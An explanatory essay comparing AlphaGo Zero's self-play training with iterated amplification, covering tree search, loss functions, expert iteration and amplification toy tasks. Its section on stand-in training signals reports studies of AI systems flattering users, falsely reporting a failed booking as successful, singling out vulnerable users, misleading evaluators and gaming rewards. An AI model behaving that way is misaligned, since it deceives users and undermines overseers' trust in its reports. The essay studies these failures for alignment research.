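# AlphaGo Zero as a working analogue of iterated amplification and distillation

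## The problem of training beyond human judgement, and the comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that no person could carry out or check unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who went on to develop it at OpenAI, published the core idea in October 2016. A year later DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and became stronger than any human player. Christiano argued that DeepMind had trained it much as he had proposed. In both cases a slow process calls a neural network many times to reach a better decision than the network would reach in one pass, and the network then learns to produce that decision directly.

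The comparison matters because AlphaGo Zero worked, while by late 2018 Christiano and his colleagues had tried iterated amplification only on toy problems. How much of AlphaGo Zero's success carries over to iterated amplification depends on the problem Christiano wanted to solve, which has little to do with games.

### Where a training signal comes from

Training adjusts a neural network in response to some measure of how well it is doing, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) calls a training signal. The signal can be a set of correct answers to copy, as in supervised learning, or a reward, as in reinforcement learning, where a number scores what the system did. The network serves as the system's policy, the rule that gives each possible move or answer a probability, and training changes that policy. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more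 probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The standard mathematics of both methods takes the signal as given, but in practice somebody has to produce it.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by who or what can provide the training signal. Some tasks have an algorithmic signal. For example, a computer can determine the winner of a finished game of Go without human judgement. Other tasks have a human signal. Nobody can write down a formula for driving well, but a competent driver can demonstrate it, or watch a car and judge how it did.

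Designing a city's transit system fits neither description. No single planner can take in all the relevant facts, and a planner's opinion of a finished design may be far from right. One could build the thing and see how it fares, but each data point would then take about ten years to arrive. Christiano and colleagues described such tasks as "beyond human scale", and mentioned economic policy, scientific research and the security of large computer networks as further cases. Their grid of examples crosses the source of the signal with the style of learning:

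| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018 most machine learning meant supervised learning from human labels or reinforcement learning from a scripted reward. Reinforcement learning from human judgements was fairly new, though it has since become a routine stage in training language models. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for training on tasks beyond human judgement, and iterated amplification was their attempt at one.

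### What goes wrong with a stand-in

When developers can't get the right signal, they tend to use a short-term measure that usually goes along with it. This can work well until a system optimises the measure hard, and then the measure stops being a good guide to the goal. Christiano and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." OpenAI met a small case in a boat-racing video game, where a system rewarded for points learned to spin in circles collecting them without ever finishing the race.

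The 2018 paper also gives the example of a company that wants its AI to benefit society in the long run, which is very hard to measure, and uses user-reported satisfaction instead because it is easy to measure. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system that maximises satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

A mild version of this appeared in a real product seven years later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably helped to weaken the main signal that kept flattery in check. The diagnosis is tentative because the company had combined several changes at once.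 More worryingly, the update had done well on the usual tests, and the users who tried it had liked it. Only some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Flattery was not limited to that release. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. That figure does not measure how much of the flattery comes from training on ratings.

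A controlled experiment is better evidence for the causal link. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small open model that already had safety training and trained it over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had returned an error, and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like setting where only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Extra safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to remove the behaviour.

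Williams and colleagues used simulated users and concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in deployed products. But the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, which shows how quickly training can exploit a gap once there is one. In preliminary runs, the researchers got similar results with a variant of expert iteration, the family of methods to which AlphaGo Zero belongs. In these methods, a network learns to copy the output of a stronger procedure built around the network itself. This kind of training therefore doesn't prevent the problem if a gameable rating decides what counts as stronger.

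Evidence from real human raters is shakier. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on approximations of human approval, then gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten to check a computer program. After the training, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs, while the answers barely improved. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post that re-examines the code, attributes much of the result to bugs. It reports that correcting one of the experiments removed the support for the original claim, though it still accepts that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive seems real, but its strength in ordinary training is an open question.

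The problem can also arise without training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models with no task-specific training and found that they scored high on the reward they could observe but worse on safety objectives hidden from them.

### Copying people or optimising outcomes

Safety researchers say these systems lack alignment, a word with several meanings. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) uses it narrowly, calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is aligned in this sense, as long as the assistant thought the employer wanted apples. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

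Christiano admitted that the definition is imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He also warned against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans mostly do not pursue it. Similarly, a model trained on thumbs-up clicks need not be trying to collect clicks. A bad reward is a problem because it gives little assurance about what the model is trying to do.

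One way to avoid bad rewards is to have the system copy people. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an early summary of Christiano's scheme, described the resulting trade-off as a spectrum, with an AI personal assistant as the example. At the narrow end, the assistant learns to do what a human assistant would do, either by imitating one or by being rated on how reasonable each small step looks. At the broad end, the assistant acts and receives a sparse reward based on how satisfied its user is with the eventual consequences. In another broad method, the assistant infers the user's deep, long-term values from behaviour and acts on those.

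Broad training lets the assistant discover strategies that no human would have thought of. This is dangerous because the objective will in practice be a proxy, and even a nearly correct proxy may have a disastrous optimum. Narrow training lowers the risk, without removing it, by keeping the assistant within the range of known human behaviour. It also limits how good the assistant's decisions can be. A perfect copy of a human assistant could run faster than the original and many times in parallel, but no single decision it made would be better than the human's. Cotra presents iterated amplification as an attempt to exceed this limit without moving to broad training.

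### Christiano's claim of 19 October 2017

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017 (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). The program starts from random play and chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, guided by a neural network. The network then learns to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game, and the updated network guides the next round of search. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

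AlphaGo Zero is a strange result on Cotra's spectrum. Its network only imitates and predicts, which sounds like narrow training, yet it ended up far beyond any human player because the search it imitated was usually somewhat better than the network.

The next day, Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy", referring to his own strategy. In his scheme, a larger process calls a weak policy many times, for instance to break a question into pieces and answer each one, and so makes better decisions than a single call would. This step is amplification. The policy then learns to match those decisions in a single call, a step now known as distillation, and the larger process repeats with the improved policy.

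The claim about safety rests on a contrast between two ways of saying where training is headed. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function R and looks for the policy π that scores highest on it:

π* = argmax E[R(π)]

Everything then depends on R, and for the transit system or the personal assistant nobody knows how to write a faithful one. AlphaGo Zero permits a different description. Let Amplify(π) stand for the stronger player that results from running tree search with π as its guide. Training pulls π towards Amplify(π), which itself moves as π improves, and the chase can come to rest only where

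π* = Amplify(π*)

This is a fixed point, where further search no longer changes the policy's answers. R does not appear in the equation. The designer instead has to supply a method for improving a policy.

Christiano argued that if somebody found a method of improvement that also preserved alignment, the same algorithm would yield policies that were both very powerful and aligned. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction, starting from a policy that is aligned or close to it. If amplification preserves alignment, the larger process is aligned too. If the copying step also preserves it, the next policy is both aligned and stronger, and the process can repeat for as long as amplification keeps helping. Either step could fail to preserve alignment. Christiano's post concentrates on amplification, but one reader replied that making the copying step safe looked like the hardest part.

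Being a fixed point doesn't make a policy good, either. If Amplify returned every policy unchanged, every policy would be a fixed point, including bad ones, so the quality of a fixed point depends on what Amplify does. In Go, the rules help by determining who won. Christiano agreed in the discussion under his post that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this respect than iterated amplification in general.

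*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* also rules out the most literal way of carrying the method over, saying that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. The post gives no reason, but a commenter suggested a plausible one. Tree search maximises whatever computable objective the programmer writes down, and strongly optimising an imperfect objective recreates the original alignment problem. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo Zero only to win at Go, so more search could only help. But a tree search over possible replies to a customer, with predicted satisfaction as the goal, would be very efficient at finding manipulative replies.

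Christiano's candidate was to let the policy "think longer". If the starting policy already "wants" to be aligned, in some sense, then more thinking might make it both smarter and more aligned. Christiano and colleagues later described how this could work for the transit system. Copies of the model would estimate costs, forecast ridership and look for risks in each design, and a human would decide how to weigh the answers, making value judgements small enough for a person to handle. According to OpenAI, iterated amplification differs from AlphaGo Zero's expert iteration in that it builds up a training signal from scratch instead of reinforcing one that already exists.

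In another post from 2017, Christiano put the chance that his basic strategy could eventually train safe agents at the state of the art at "perhaps as high as 50%". Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and later a prominent critic of iterated amplification, did not share Christiano's optimism but also saw the resemblance. He wrote in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that DeepMind had trained its network by "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification". Yudkowsky was struck by the speed of progress. The program had discarded centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go and played better as a result, and machines had gone from posing no threat to professionals to far outclassing them in about two years.

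## How AlphaGo Zero trains itself

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A game between computers can last around 300 moves, far too many for any machine to check every continuation. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), the robotics researcher Eric Jang, who spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, explains how a neural network makes the search smaller. Its move probabilities narrow the search to a few plausible moves at each turn, and its value estimate lets the search judge a position without playing the game out.

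AlphaGo Zero uses one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2017) describes its training in detail.

### The network

The network is a function f whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ:

(p, v) = f(s)

The input s is the position, given as the stones now on the board, the stones at each of the previous seven turns, and the colour to play. The history is needed because Go forbids certain repetitions, so the current stones alone do not determine which moves are legal.

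The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing, and p_a is the probability of move a. The output v is the value estimate for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a v of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning. Before training, the parameters are random, so p and v are meaningless.

### The search

At each turn, AlphaGo Zero runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The current position is the root of the tree and each branch is a move. For every move a from a position s, the program stores a prior probability P(s, a), which comes from the network's p, and a visit count N(s, a), the number of simulations that have gone through that move. It also stores Q(s, a), the average value from those simulations. N and Q start at zero.

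A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. In each position it takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum under the square root counts the visits to all moves b available from that position. The constant c_puct sets how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. U is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as a move collects visits.

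Suppose that only three moves, A, B and C, are legal, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and set c_puct to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Four simulations have run, three through A with an average value of 0.1 and one through B with a value of 0.3. The scores are then:

- A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.40
- B: 0.3 + 0.3 × 2/2 = 0.60
- C: 0 + 0.1 × 2/1 = 0.20

The fifth simulation goes through B, although the network rated A twice as likely. B will keep getting visits if it keeps returning good values, but poor values will lower its Q and the search will go back to A.

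When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and calls the network once. The probabilities p become the priors for the moves from that position. The program then goes back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and averaging v into its Q. The sign of v alternates between levels because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

The search gets its values from the rules of Go as well as from the network. Silver and colleagues list the rules first among the Go knowledge that the program receives. The program uses them to work out the position after each move and to score any simulation that reaches the end of a game. It scores by the Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position without deciding which stones are "really" dead. Some of the values that go into Q late in a game are therefore exact results, but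 early in a game the simulations stop far short of the end, so practically every value is the network's estimate.

After 1,600 simulations the program converts the visit counts at the root into search probabilities π:

π_a = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply π favours the most-visited move. With τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As τ approaches zero, the most-visited move takes all the probability. In training games AlphaGo Zero uses τ = 1 for the first 30 moves, to produce varied openings, and a temperature close to zero after that. It also mixes 25% random noise into the priors at the root, so that the search may try moves to which the network gives low probability.

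Choosing the move with the most visits is more robust than choosing the one with the highest average value, Q. A single overestimate can give a move a high Q, but a move collects hundreds of visits only if it keeps scoring well as the search looks deeper.

### From finished game to training data

The program plays both sides of each training game. A game ends when both players pass, when it reaches 722 moves, or when one side resigns. Each position s yields one training example (s, π, z), where z is +1 if the player whose turn it was won the game and −1 if they lost.

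A player resigns to save computing time when its own search rates the position as nearly hopeless, so the program's judgement, rather than the rules, decides the result of those games. To limit mistaken resignations, Silver and colleagues turned off resignation in 10% of games and played them to the end. They used these games to set the resignation threshold so that a side that would have resigned went on to win less than 5% of the time.

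Training changes θ so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. In the second term, π · log p is the sum of π_a log p_a over all moves, so the term is large when the network gives little probability to moves that the search favoured. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c, here 0.0001. It penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples.

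Continue with the three-move position, and say that the search finished with 400 visits to A, 1,120 to B and 80 to C. With τ = 1 and natural logarithms, the policy term comes out like this:

| Move | Network's probability p | Visits | Search probability π | −π log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,120 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.1 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1,600 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

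Most of the loss comes from B, which the network gave too little probability. The loss can't fall below 0.75, its value when p exactly equals π, because the target itself spreads probability over several moves. Training can therefore remove only the other 0.34. It changes the network's score for each move in proportion to the gap between p and π, raising the score for B in proportion to 0.40 and lowering the scores for A and C in proportion to 0.35 and 0.05.

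Suppose the network gave v = 0.2 and the player lost, so z = −1. The value loss is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training pushes v down, which may be the wrong direction. If players win 60% of the games that go through this position, then 0.2 was the best possible estimate, and even a perfect network would have an average loss of 0.96 there. One result is a very noisy estimate of a position's value, but the noise averages out over many games.

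The defeat doesn't change the policy target, so the network still learns to copy the search's preference for B. Jang contrasts this with simpler reinforcement learning, which makes every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely, even though a lost game may contain many excellent moves. AlphaGo Zero instead gets a separate correction for each move.

Each training step averaged the loss over 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 steps, the new network played a 400-game match against the best one so far, with both using search. The new network replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of the games, a margin meant to prevent a network from being chosen by luck. Whichever network was best then generated the next 25,000 games.

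### Policy improvement and policy evaluation

Silver and colleagues describe this cycle as a form of policy iteration, a classic reinforcement learning method that alternates between policy improvement and policy evaluation. Policy improvement turns a policy into a better one. Policy evaluation estimates how well a policy does, meaning how often it wins from each position.

In AlphaGo Zero, tree search both improves and evaluates the policy. It improves the policy because π usually selects much stronger moves than p, an advantage that depends on the quality of the value estimates. It evaluates the policy when the improved player finishes a game against itself, since the result z is a sample of how that player fares from each position in the game. Since the search-assisted player produces these results, v learns to predict who would win if both sides searched. Training then fits the network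 to π and z. Silver and colleagues call this step a projection, because the network can only approximate what the search did.

Christiano's amplification corresponds to policy improvement, and his distillation corresponds to the fitting step. Policy evaluation has no obvious counterpart in his short description.

That description, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, needs correcting. Christiano introduced the move probabilities and the value function, then wrote that "once we have these two functions" the program picks its moves by tree search, which reads as though DeepMind trained the network first and added the search afterwards. The 2015 version, AlphaGo Fan, did work that way. DeepMind trained its networks on human games and then by self-play without tree search, and combined them with the search for actual matches. AlphaGo Zero searches from its first training game, when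 the network is still random, and the search supplies what the network learns. The correction helps Christiano's case, since the moving target that made AlphaGo Zero interesting as an analogy exists only because the search is part of training.

Christiano also described the amplification scheme as "MCTS + using a rollout to see who wins". Rollouts are fast, random games that other Go programs play from a position to the end to estimate who is ahead. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee combined rollout results with the network's estimates. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts, which Silver and Hassabis listed among its differences from earlier versions. Jang also left them out when rebuilding the program, which made it much faster. The self-play games that produce z could also be called rollouts, but they belong to policy evaluation rather than to the search that amplifies the network. Without rollouts,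 the search relies on the network's own value estimates for most of a game, so it depends less directly on the final result than Christiano's wording suggests.

Christiano wrote in the post that AlphaGo Zero learns its two functions by supervised learning, whereas DeepMind describes the program as learning solely by reinforcement. The difference is mostly one of vocabulary. Each update fits the network to fixed targets, as in supervised learning, but the program generates those targets through self-play, and they improve as the program does.

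### Results

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, starting from random parameters each time. The first run lasted about three days and used a network built from 20 repeated units called residual blocks. In that time the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it played the 100–0 match against AlphaGo Lee under the same conditions as the Seoul match, with two hours of thinking time for each player. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

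The second run used 40 blocks, twice as many as the first, and played about 29 million games over about forty days. DeepMind then held a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move, and rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The ratings include the results of AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on programs playing each other are unrealistically high.

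| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, is the most informative opponent here. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it first trained on human games and used rollouts and hand-designed board features. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 in a match with two-hour time controls. Human knowledge was evidently not necessary and may have held Master back, although AlphaGo Zero's advantage could also reflect differences in training time.

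The most important comparison for iterated amplification is between the top and bottom rows, which rate the same network with and without search. Without search, the network makes a single pass and plays its most probable move. It rates only slightly below AlphaGo Fan, which used search on 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion. Yet after forty days of training the network to copy the search, search still added 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though nobody played enough games to check this.

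Earlier work had suggested that a program learning by playing itself could oscillate, learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout training, without oscillations or this kind of forgetting.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was the stronger player early on, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network predicted professional players' moves correctly 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days. AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. Because AlphaGo Zero was stronger despite predicting human moves less accurately, the results suggest that it had learned a different way of playing, and had not just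 learned the human way faster.

AlphaGo Zero also learned skills in a different order from human players. After three hours it played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. But it learned ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners learn early, only much later in training.

Other programs have since confirmed that the method works. AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor, beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It also won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a leading program for the Japanese game shogi, and lost none of 100 against the chess program Stockfish. ELF OpenGo, an open-source reimplementation from outside DeepMind, reached superhuman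 strength after two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020).

Training has since become much cheaper. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source program that learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF OpenGo, measured by calls to the network. Jang estimates that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

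### Expert iteration and the game of Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, developed the same algorithm independently of DeepMind and named it expert iteration. The title of their paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, refers to the psychological theory that people reason both by fast intuition and by slow deliberation. In their terms, the network is the apprentice and plays the part of intuition, while the tree search is the expert and plays the part of deliberation.

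Anthony and colleagues tested the method on a small 9 × 9 board of Hex, a game in which each player tries to join two opposite edges of a board of hexagonal cells with an unbroken chain of stones. They had roughly 100,000 times less computing power than DeepMind, and working at this smaller scale let them study the parts of the loop separately.

The researchers first tested what the apprentice should copy. They ran an ordinary tree search with 10,000 simulations per move on 100,000 positions, then trained one network to predict the move that the search chose and another to predict each move's share of the visits. The second target is the π of AlphaGo Zero at a temperature of 1. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When the search finds two moves almost equally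 good, their visit shares are similar, so a network trained on visit shares is penalised only slightly for confusing them and can be more accurate in positions where the choice matters.

After training on 300,000 further positions, the visit-share network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. A single pass of the network was now about as good as 10,000 simulations. The researchers then put the network inside the search, and the combination won 97% of games against the original search. Doubling the original search's simulations won 56%. The network's guidance helped far more than extra computing, even though it made each simulation take about twice as long.

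Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration, which repeats this cycle, with the main alternative, REINFORCE. REINFORCE adjusts a network directly according to whether it wins or loses, and DeepMind had used it in the original AlphaGo. Over five training runs, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and improved steadily at each iteration. Anthony and colleagues attribute the stability to the search, which considers many replies to each move and so doesn't overfit to one opponent's habits. They didn't use the 55% test that DeepMind applied to each new network, so the test can't be essential to smooth learning, at least in Hex. Later in training, the fast apprentices comfortably beat the slower experts from a few rounds before, which iterated amplification would also need.

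The finished program beat MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. It won 75.3% of games when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. MoHex used hand-written theorem-proving to discard bad moves, while the new program was given only the rules. MoHex 2.0 was stronger but unavailable for comparison, so Anthony and colleagues claimed only that their program was competitive with the best.

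In a follow-up, *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues did beat MoHex 2.0 on the same size of board, and they examined how the choice of expert affects training. They ran the loop with three searches: the usual tree search, one that kept its way of choosing moves fixed throughout each search, and one that adapted a copy of the network during each search instead of building a tree. With the same network behind all three, the tree search was on average about 20 Elo points stronger than the adapting search, which was about 65 points stronger than the fixed one. These differences were small, but they compounded over a full training run, and the networks that learned from better searches ended up significantly stronger. A modest weakness in the amplification step can therefore grow large over many rounds.

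The same experiments show that tree search helped less as training went on. Adding 800 simulations of search to the bare network gained 481 Elo points near the start of one training run, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. Christiano's picture of training as a chase towards a fixed point predicts this kind of decline. Part of the decline may come from the test, because the players had to start from every legal first move, and many of these give one side a large advantage, which reduces the measured differences between strong players. But search still helped at the end of the run, so the network had not reached a fixed point even on a 9 × 9 board.

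## How iterated amplification runs the same loop on questions

Iterated amplification keeps the cycle of expert iteration but replaces the tree search with a person who splits questions into smaller ones. Cotra reduced the scheme to a few lines of pseudocode:

    A ← random initialisation
    repeat:
        A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

H is the human overseer and A is the model, and each round starts with the model that the last round trained.

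Cotra left both procedures unspecified. Christiano and colleagues specified them in 2018, choosing question answering as a task broad enough to make the model a useful assistant. In their version, H amplifies the model by delegating subquestions to copies of it, and the model then learns from the results by supervised learning.

### The agent, the human and four processes

Christiano and colleagues call the model X, and it answers questions on its own. The composite system, in which H works with several copies of X, is Amplify^H(X).

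To answer a question Q, H writes a first subquestion Q₁ and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. H reads A₁, writes Q₂, and continues for a fixed number k of subquestions before writing the final answer A. The computer saves the whole exchange as a transcript:

τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A)

H does not need to take in the whole problem. For instance, H can often split up a question about a hundred-page design document after reading only small parts of the document.

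X needs far more training examples than a person could produce this way, so a second model, H′, learns to predict H's next subquestion or final answer from the transcript so far. Training H′ should take much less data than training X, because H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. Draw a question Q from a distribution D, answer it with Amplify^H(X), and save the transcript.
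2. Train H′ to predict every decision that H made in the saved transcripts.
3. Draw more questions, answer them with H′ in H's place, and save each question with its answer.
4. Train X by supervised learning to give those answers directly.

The person takes part only in process 1. H′ has to keep learning throughout, because it must react to X's answers as H would, and those answers change as X improves. To make the training target more stable, Christiano and colleagues answered subquestions using a version of X whose parameters were a running average over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training data, rather than the latest X. AlphaGo Zero had a comparable safeguard, since only the best network so far could generate games.

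At the start X answers at random and is no help, so H can correctly answer only the questions that a person could answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones that X can now answer, and X learns to copy these answers too. Over time H's job shifts from supplying the answers to coordinating copies of X, and X may eventually take over parts of the coordination, such as choosing subquestions.

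OpenAI illustrated iterated amplification with an example from computer security. A person splits the task of defending a network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. They keep splitting until they reach tasks a person can do directly, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

### Thirteen applications of a permutation

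One of Christiano and colleagues' toy tasks shows the full mechanism. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item in a list to an item in the same list, with no two items going to the same place. The task is to find where an item x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x). In the experiments, the lists had up to 64 items and k was below 64. A short program stood in for the human. It could always look up a single application of σ correctly, but it had to query X for the result of more than one.

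Suppose σ is a permutation of eight items that sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 back to 1, and moves 4, 7 and 6 among themselves. To find where 13 applications of σ send item 1, H splits 13 into 6 + 6 + 1. H asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 3, then asks X for σ⁶(3) and gets 5. H then looks up σ(5) and returns the answer, 2. H asks the subquestions one at a time because the second depends on the answer to the first.

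X learned to answer questions about σ⁶ in the same way. The rule halves the exponent, rounding down, and adds one lookup if the exponent was odd, so 13 reduces to 6, then 3, then 1.

| Question | What H asks | Where the replies come from |
|---|---|---|
| σ³(1) | σ(1) = 3, σ(3) = 5, σ(5) = 2 | Lookups |
| σ⁶(1) | σ³(1) = 2, σ³(2) = 3 | X, once it has learned σ³ |
| σ¹³(1) | σ⁶(1) = 3, σ⁶(3) = 5, σ(5) = 2 | X, once it has learned σ⁶, and one lookup |

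If nobody trained X between levels, H would have to expand every subquestion down to single lookups. For σ¹³, H would open two questions about σ⁶, each of those would lead to two about σ³, and each of these would need three lookups. With the final single step, that makes 13 lookups, as many as following the permutation by hand, and σ⁶³ would take 63. Once X has learned the level below, σ⁶³ takes two calls to X and one lookup. After another round of training, it takes one call.

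Mistakes can accumulate from one level to the next. If X answers 95% of σ⁶ questions correctly and its errors are independent, H gets two correct replies in a row only about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern in training, where Amplify^H'(X) was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, and X was always a little less accurate than the process it was copying.

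The designer also has to choose X's training questions. If the designer drew exponents uniformly from 2 to 63, more than half the questions would belong to the top level, 32 and above, and only 2 in 62 would concern σ² or σ³, on which all the others depend. Christiano and colleagues therefore gave each of the five levels the same probability. AlphaGo Zero requires no such planning because self-play supplies its training positions. For realistic questions, the designer would have to predict which subquestions H is likely to ask and make sure that D covers them.

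### Comparing two transit systems

Anyone who splits the permutation question correctly gets the same answer, but correct ways of splitting the transit system question, where H has to say which of two designs is better, can lead to different answers.

H might begin by asking about usefulness, cost and risk. Usefulness splits into the needs of particular groups of riders, a forecast of how many people will travel, and an estimate of speeds and delays. The forecast splits into measuring current use, correcting the measurements and extending the trend. Comparable projects elsewhere can provide estimates of construction costs.

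Most of these are hard questions of fact. But the branch on costs also includes how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. X can estimate interest rates and what the city could earn by investing elsewhere, but it cannot look up how much the city ought to care about costs that fall on residents in thirty years.

Suppose X reports that the first design costs a fifth less and that the second reaches a district that has no service now. Two people could read the same reports and choose differently without either making a mistake. The answer X learns to reproduce would then depend on which of them was H.

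By design, nobody writes down what makes a transit system good. The standard exists only in how H combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will pick up H's values while it learns to do the work, so that nobody has to specify a goal first and then train a capable system to pursue it. X would then learn H's blind spots too.

The decomposition can be inefficient. If ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. Christiano and colleagues think that people could split real planning problems at least that well, but their toy tasks could not test this.

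### The two loops side by side

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | The network, which gives move probabilities and a value estimate | X, which gives an answer |
| Slow process | Monte Carlo tree search | Amplify^H(X), with H′ usually in H's place |
| What the model copies | Search probabilities | Assembled answers |
| Source of practice problems | Positions from self-play | Questions from a distribution that the designer chooses |
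| Standard of success | The rules of Go | H's judgement in splitting questions and combining answers |

The table has no separate entry for a value estimate in iterated amplification because X does not produce one, but H can ask X how good something is. One of the other toy tasks, finding the shortest path between two points in a network, works this way. To choose the first step, the scripted H asks X for a suggestion, gets a second candidate either from X or at random, and keeps whichever one X rates as closer to the destination. This looks much more like AlphaGo Zero's search than halving an exponent does, since the model both proposes moves and compares them.

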